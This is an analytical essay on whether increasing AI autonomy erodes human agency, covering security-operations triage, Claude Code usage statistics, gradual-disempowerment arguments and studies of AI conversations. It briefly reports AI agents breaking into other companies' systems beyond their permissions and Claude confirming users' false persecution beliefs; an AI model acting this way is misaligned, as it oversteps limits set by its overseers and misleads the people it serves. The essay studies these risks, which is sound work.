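AI systems sometimes make decisions that nobody made before. In the global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite, security teams ignored about two-thirds of their alerts. If software began to judge those alerts, it would make about two-thirds of a team's judgements, but the analysts would still make as many as before. They would be worse off only if the software also took over alerts they used to examine, or if managers concluded that the team needed fewer analysts.

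Programming offers some evidence that people are taking on new kinds of work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Outside software jobs, use grew fastest among managers, salespeople and lawyers. A lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in a folder of contracts has to decide which clauses matter, and might never have attempted the project without the agent. However, the lawyer might otherwise have hired a programmer, who would have made some of those decisions, and the data cannot show which would have happened.

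The share of decisions that AI systems make is hard to determine. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

A person's overall share of decisions would depend on how many planning and execution decisions a session contains. In a session with ten of each, a person who makes the average 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions makes 7 + 2 = 9 decisions out of 20, or 45%. In a session with 10 planning and 90 execution decisions, the same person makes 7 + 18 = 25 out of 100, or 25%. Their overall share is nearly half what it was in the first session, although they have as much say over what gets built.

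People with more expertise in a task also delegated more of it. Claude took about five actions after a typical instruction from a novice and about 12 after one from an expert. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. But Claude rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by looking at who corrected whom, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. An average over seven months also doesn't show whether people's share of the decisions was falling.

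The number of decisions a person makes is a poor measure of their agency. Swarup lists six ways an adversary could reduce someone's agency: blocking their actions, spoiling their planning, steering their desires, convincing them that what they want is unachievable, corrupting the way they form beliefs, or leaving them with only bad options. Several of these would leave the number of decisions unchanged. An analyst who closes 40 tickets a day based on false drafts makes as many decisions as one who relies on accurate drafts, but is less able to keep intruders out.

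Tools can also extend agency by making new actions possible. An analyst who no longer copies addresses between browser tabs has given up many small choices but may have lost nothing of value. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and a better version would be based on whether people can still get the outcomes they judge to be right.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

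Engineers have often assumed that more automation means less human control. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation on a single scale. At the tenth, the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this scale "mind-limiting" because it covers only cases where human control falls as automation rises. He proposes two scales, one for automation and one for human control, and wants designers to seek high levels of both.

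A restatement of Shneiderman's framework, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), describes two failures. Over-automation combines high automation with low human control, as when the blocking script cuts off a professor in the middle of an online exam. Over-control is the reverse, as when an analyst insists on doing a lookup by hand that software does reliably. The university's AI system came closer to Shneiderman's ideal because it chose its own lookups but analysts could overrule it.

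Two separate scales make the combination possible but do not guarantee it. A person may have a stop button but too little time to use it. At the Australian bank, for example, staff could not realistically have stepped in before the software isolated part of the cloud system. A designer who counted the stop button as high control would overstate what the staff could do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving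 each step to watching and stepping in.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures are also compatible with less supervision overall. Someone who must approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving actions individually, interrupting is the main way to object while Claude is working, so interruptions should become more frequent even if the person objects to fewer actions than before. Users who found the product hard to control may also have left before becoming experienced.

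Other figures in the same report show people stepping in less. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among outside customers, a person was involved in 87% of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. They are probably also the tasks where an early mistake is hardest to find later.

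Autonomy grew mainly in unusual sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat from mid-January 2026. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, so it probably reflects what users allowed as well as what the models could do. The figures come from one vendor's account of its own product, and use has probably changed since.

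### Where the discretion goes

When an AI system handles individual cases, people can still decide how it should handle them. Suppose 20 analysts each judge 50 tunnel alerts a year, until one of them writes an instruction for the AI system that settles all 1,000. That analyst now has far more influence over tunnel alerts, and the other 19 have far less. The amount of human discretion may be much the same, but one person now holds it, and a mistake in that instruction affects every alert.

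Moving discretion into instructions also has a limit. Once an instruction settles a question, that question no longer requires expert judgement. If the instructions cover nearly everything, the analysts judge only the rare cases that nobody foresaw. If the system applies the instructions to those cases too, nobody judges them, even though people wrote all the rules.

Who writes the instructions matters a great deal. Analysts at the university wrote many of their own, while the Australian bank set the limits on automatic action itself. Vendors also decide more than they may appear to. For example, Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings, so Anthropic's choice of default affects how much supervision the company later observes among new users. Practitioners have some control over a default if they can change it, but not if their manager has locked the settings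 or their vendor offers none.

The security industry tends to describe such changes favourably. *Trust and judgement*, a TechRadar opinion article, predicts that AI agents will bring "a redistribution of judgement, rather than a reduction in human involvement". Its author is a field CTO at Splunk, which sells software to security operations centres. The article claims, without giving figures, that agents will take over alert queues and context gathering, senior analysts will spend less time firefighting, and junior analysts will encounter "higher-level thinking" earlier.

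As stated, the prediction is almost impossible to refute. Any judgement that analysts lose goes to somebody, even if that is an engineer at the vendor who has never seen the network. It becomes testable once we say that the judgement should stay with the people who work in the SOC. Several findings would then count against it:

- The SOC cuts analysts' hours as the system takes over triage, and does not move those hours to review.
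- Analysts who review the system's decisions let most planted errors through.
- Nearly all changes to the instructions come from managers or the vendor.
- Junior analysts spend their time approving drafts and no sooner get to decide difficult cases.

The evidence so far is mixed. The university's analysts changed the draft's verdict on a third of the tickets, so they did influence outcomes, but they were experienced volunteers. In Bono's trial, false "harmless" verdicts misled many analysts, so their review was much less useful than it looked. Neither study followed a team long enough to see whether managers used the time saved to take on harder cases or to cut payroll.

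The article states that responsibility stays with named leaders, usually the chief information security officer. This could make matters worse for those leaders. If judgement moves to the vendor, the officer still answers to the board for choices that nobody in the organisation made or can change.

### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument about whole societies that does not assume a fixed number of decisions. They observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

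Suppose a government depends on 200 caseworkers to run a benefits office, and orders them to stop payments to anyone who misses an appointment. Some will find reasons for exceptions, some will warn their managers, and a few may resign or talk to a newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials apply laws with discretion and that police and soldiers can refuse orders. If an AI system and five supervisors replaced the caseworkers, far fewer people could make exceptions or object. The office might adopt the system only to shorten queues, without intending to remove this check on the government.

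Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces most labour, people lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what firms produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI might compete in almost all cognitive work. Firms may stop training people for a task as soon as they expect software to do it, which makes replacement more likely.

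Because states have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, rulers have had a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. In culture, ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to die out with those communities. This limit on harmful ideas weakens if AI systems produce and spread ideas among themselves.

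Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, shifts the burden onto the institution doing the restraining. Citizens would rely on the state for their living at a time when it needed them less. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

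Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in where society is heading, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-driven activity makes land and energy too expensive for them. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, which is why the researchers think that making individual systems obedient is not enough.

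The link between need and responsiveness is probably looser than this suggests. Retired people supply little labour, yet many democracies look after them well because they vote. A defender of the thesis could answer that these states still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire. If so, the thesis concerns a situation without close precedent, and rentier states are only a partial guide to it.

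*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls "very rough" notes, accepts that wages may disappear but questions whether humanity as a whole would lose power. It argues that some people would still own the companies and machines, AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax the AI systems' income. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control. The author guesses that a world in which AI systems do as intended and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

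This objection gives most professionals little reassurance. A caseworker who can no longer influence how the state treats claimants is in much the same position whether a few owners or nobody is in charge. Even according to the notes, markets and competition could concentrate power in this way without anyone trying to seize it.

The disagreement over the few at the top is about whether formal power gives them real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king does not decide how to spend it. A future owner might likewise legally own companies whose conduct they can't really influence. One weakness of this comparison is that English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time.

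Another objection in the notes is that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-designed AI might serve their interests better than they do. This is partly a disagreement about values. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic gives up control for an hour but keeps her agency, because she chose the operation and will wake up afterwards. Handing over decisions to AI can likewise be an exercise of agency if people can take them back. Kulveit and colleagues fear a transfer that is effectively irreversible, and good results would not restore people's ability to change their minds.

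*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues, on sociological grounds, that scenarios of growing AI autonomy consider only the feedback that reinforces a trend and leave out the feedback that resists it. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fear of AI could therefore produce strikes, bans or political conflict long before the technology can do what people fear. The paper uses the term "social singularity" for this kind of disruption, caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

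Jedlička is right that the future could take paths other than steady decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that competition displaces those who hold out and that AI-assisted surveillance could make protest less effective. Neither side measures how strong resistance or these pressures against it would be. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reply to early reactions, argues that even readers who follow the economic argument turn away from its implications for states and culture. That may be true of some critics, but it does not make those outcomes more likely.

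Present conditions are little evidence for or against the claim that growing AI autonomy diminishes human agency. Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that it does, include a simplified model in which wages rise until shortly before full automation and then collapse, so rising wages now would not refute them. To make their thesis easier to check, they suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that people still create.

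Gradual disempowerment also differs from an AI agent breaking its limits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic has disclosed unauthorised intrusions by its own models. In such cases people lose control over a particular action, but they could gradually lose their judgement even while every system stayed within its permissions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly defines gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes through a single defining event.

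### Feeling in control

Psychologists have measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. When people act voluntarily, the action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. This is called intentional binding, and researchers use it to study the sense of agency without asking people about it directly.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured intentional binding in people who supervised a simulated aircraft. According to a review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants responded to a conflict alarm by choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to carry it out. They then saw whether it had worked and estimated the time since the button press. The experimenters tested four levels of automation. The more of the sequence they automated,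 the longer the interval seemed to participants, which indicated weaker binding. Binding was also related to how much agency participants said they had.

Participants did less at the higher levels, so the feeling may have been accurate. But *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part. An analyst who changes one word of a draft may feel like its author, while the engineer who wrote the system's instructions may feel nothing when the system closes a ticket at night. The experiment also concerned an effect that followed a button press, whereas a wrong verdict on an alert may come to light months later, if ever.

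A weaker feeling of authorship can still do harm. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with AI, links it to lower motivation, effort and attention. A person who feels like a spectator may stop checking the AI's work and so lose influence they could have kept. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that people's sense of control over a task depends on how reliable the assisting system is, as well as on the level of automation.

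### How much involvement workers want

Stanford's survey *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers to rate, for each of several tasks in their own occupations, how much they would want an AI to do it completely and how worried they would be about losing their job. They could also give reasons for wanting automation, such as freeing time for higher-value work. The survey then used a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 and H2 the AI drives the task, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H4 and H5 the person drives it.

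The scale is useful because it treats each task separately, so a radiologist could want H1 for filing images and H5 for telling a patient about a tumour. But it measures what workers prefer or expect, not how much influence they have. A hospital could find that every radiologist wants H4 and still buy a system that gives them H2.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used the same scale in separate surveys of workers and developers, which is a good way to find out whether the people who build the systems want what their users want. But workers had to say how much of their collaboration an AI would need "to complete this task effectively". One worker could answer H4 because they value doing the task, and another because they think AI does it badly. If AI improved, the second worker's answer would fall but the first worker's might not, and the average would not show the difference.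 Researchers who want to know what people wish to keep should ask them to assume that the AI does the task well.

### Conversations that displace a person's judgement

Some studies examine AI responses for signs of harm to people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

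Severe potential to diminish human agency was rare. The most common form, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that colleagues or government agents were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

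Under this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering by itself, since someone with satellite navigation does not need to navigate by the stars. Deferring to an adviser is not disempowering either, unless it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that the person would reject. A doctor who accepts an AI finding without checking is therefore disempowered if the finding is false but not if it is correct. This is a sensible way to judge a single case, but it means that whether a doctor who never checks is disempowered depends on luck, since the doctor's habit is the same in both cases.

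The study is also less informative about professional work than its size suggests. It covers consumer conversations, and its scale rates help with technical tasks as harmless by default, so it might miss an analyst who pasted in a wrong verdict. Claude classified the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

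Among conversations that users submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues say a change in who gave feedback could explain this. Users also gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its AI on such ratings might therefore teach it to take over people's judgement, and users' satisfaction would not reveal the problem. A SOC that evaluated its assistant by asking whether analysts liked it could miss the same problem.

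Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to the argument about society. They expect people to face competition from human-AI teams before they face it from AI alone. If these teams work faster but their output reflects their members' values less well, they could still outcompete people working without AI, and work would increasingly differ from what anyone wanted.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency. Language models play users who ask for help, and other models grade the assistants' replies on six supportive behaviours. Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values. More capable models did not consistently do better, so developers cannot assume that improving their systems will fix the problem. The test covers only replies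 to simulated users, and a supportive reply may make no difference to a real user in a hurry.

### Testing whether a person's judgement still counts

Researchers could measure human agency at work more directly by checking whether a professional's judgement changes the outcome. In a SOC, they could plant pairs of alerts that give the AI system identical information but differ in a fact that only the analyst knows, such as whether the device belongs to a student or to the payroll office. If analysts affect the outcome, the two alerts should usually end differently. If both end with whatever the draft recommended, the analysts' knowledge is not affecting the outcome, even if the records list the decisions as theirs. A team could repeat the test each year as it gives the system more autonomy, and could test the people who write the instructions as well as those who close the tickets.
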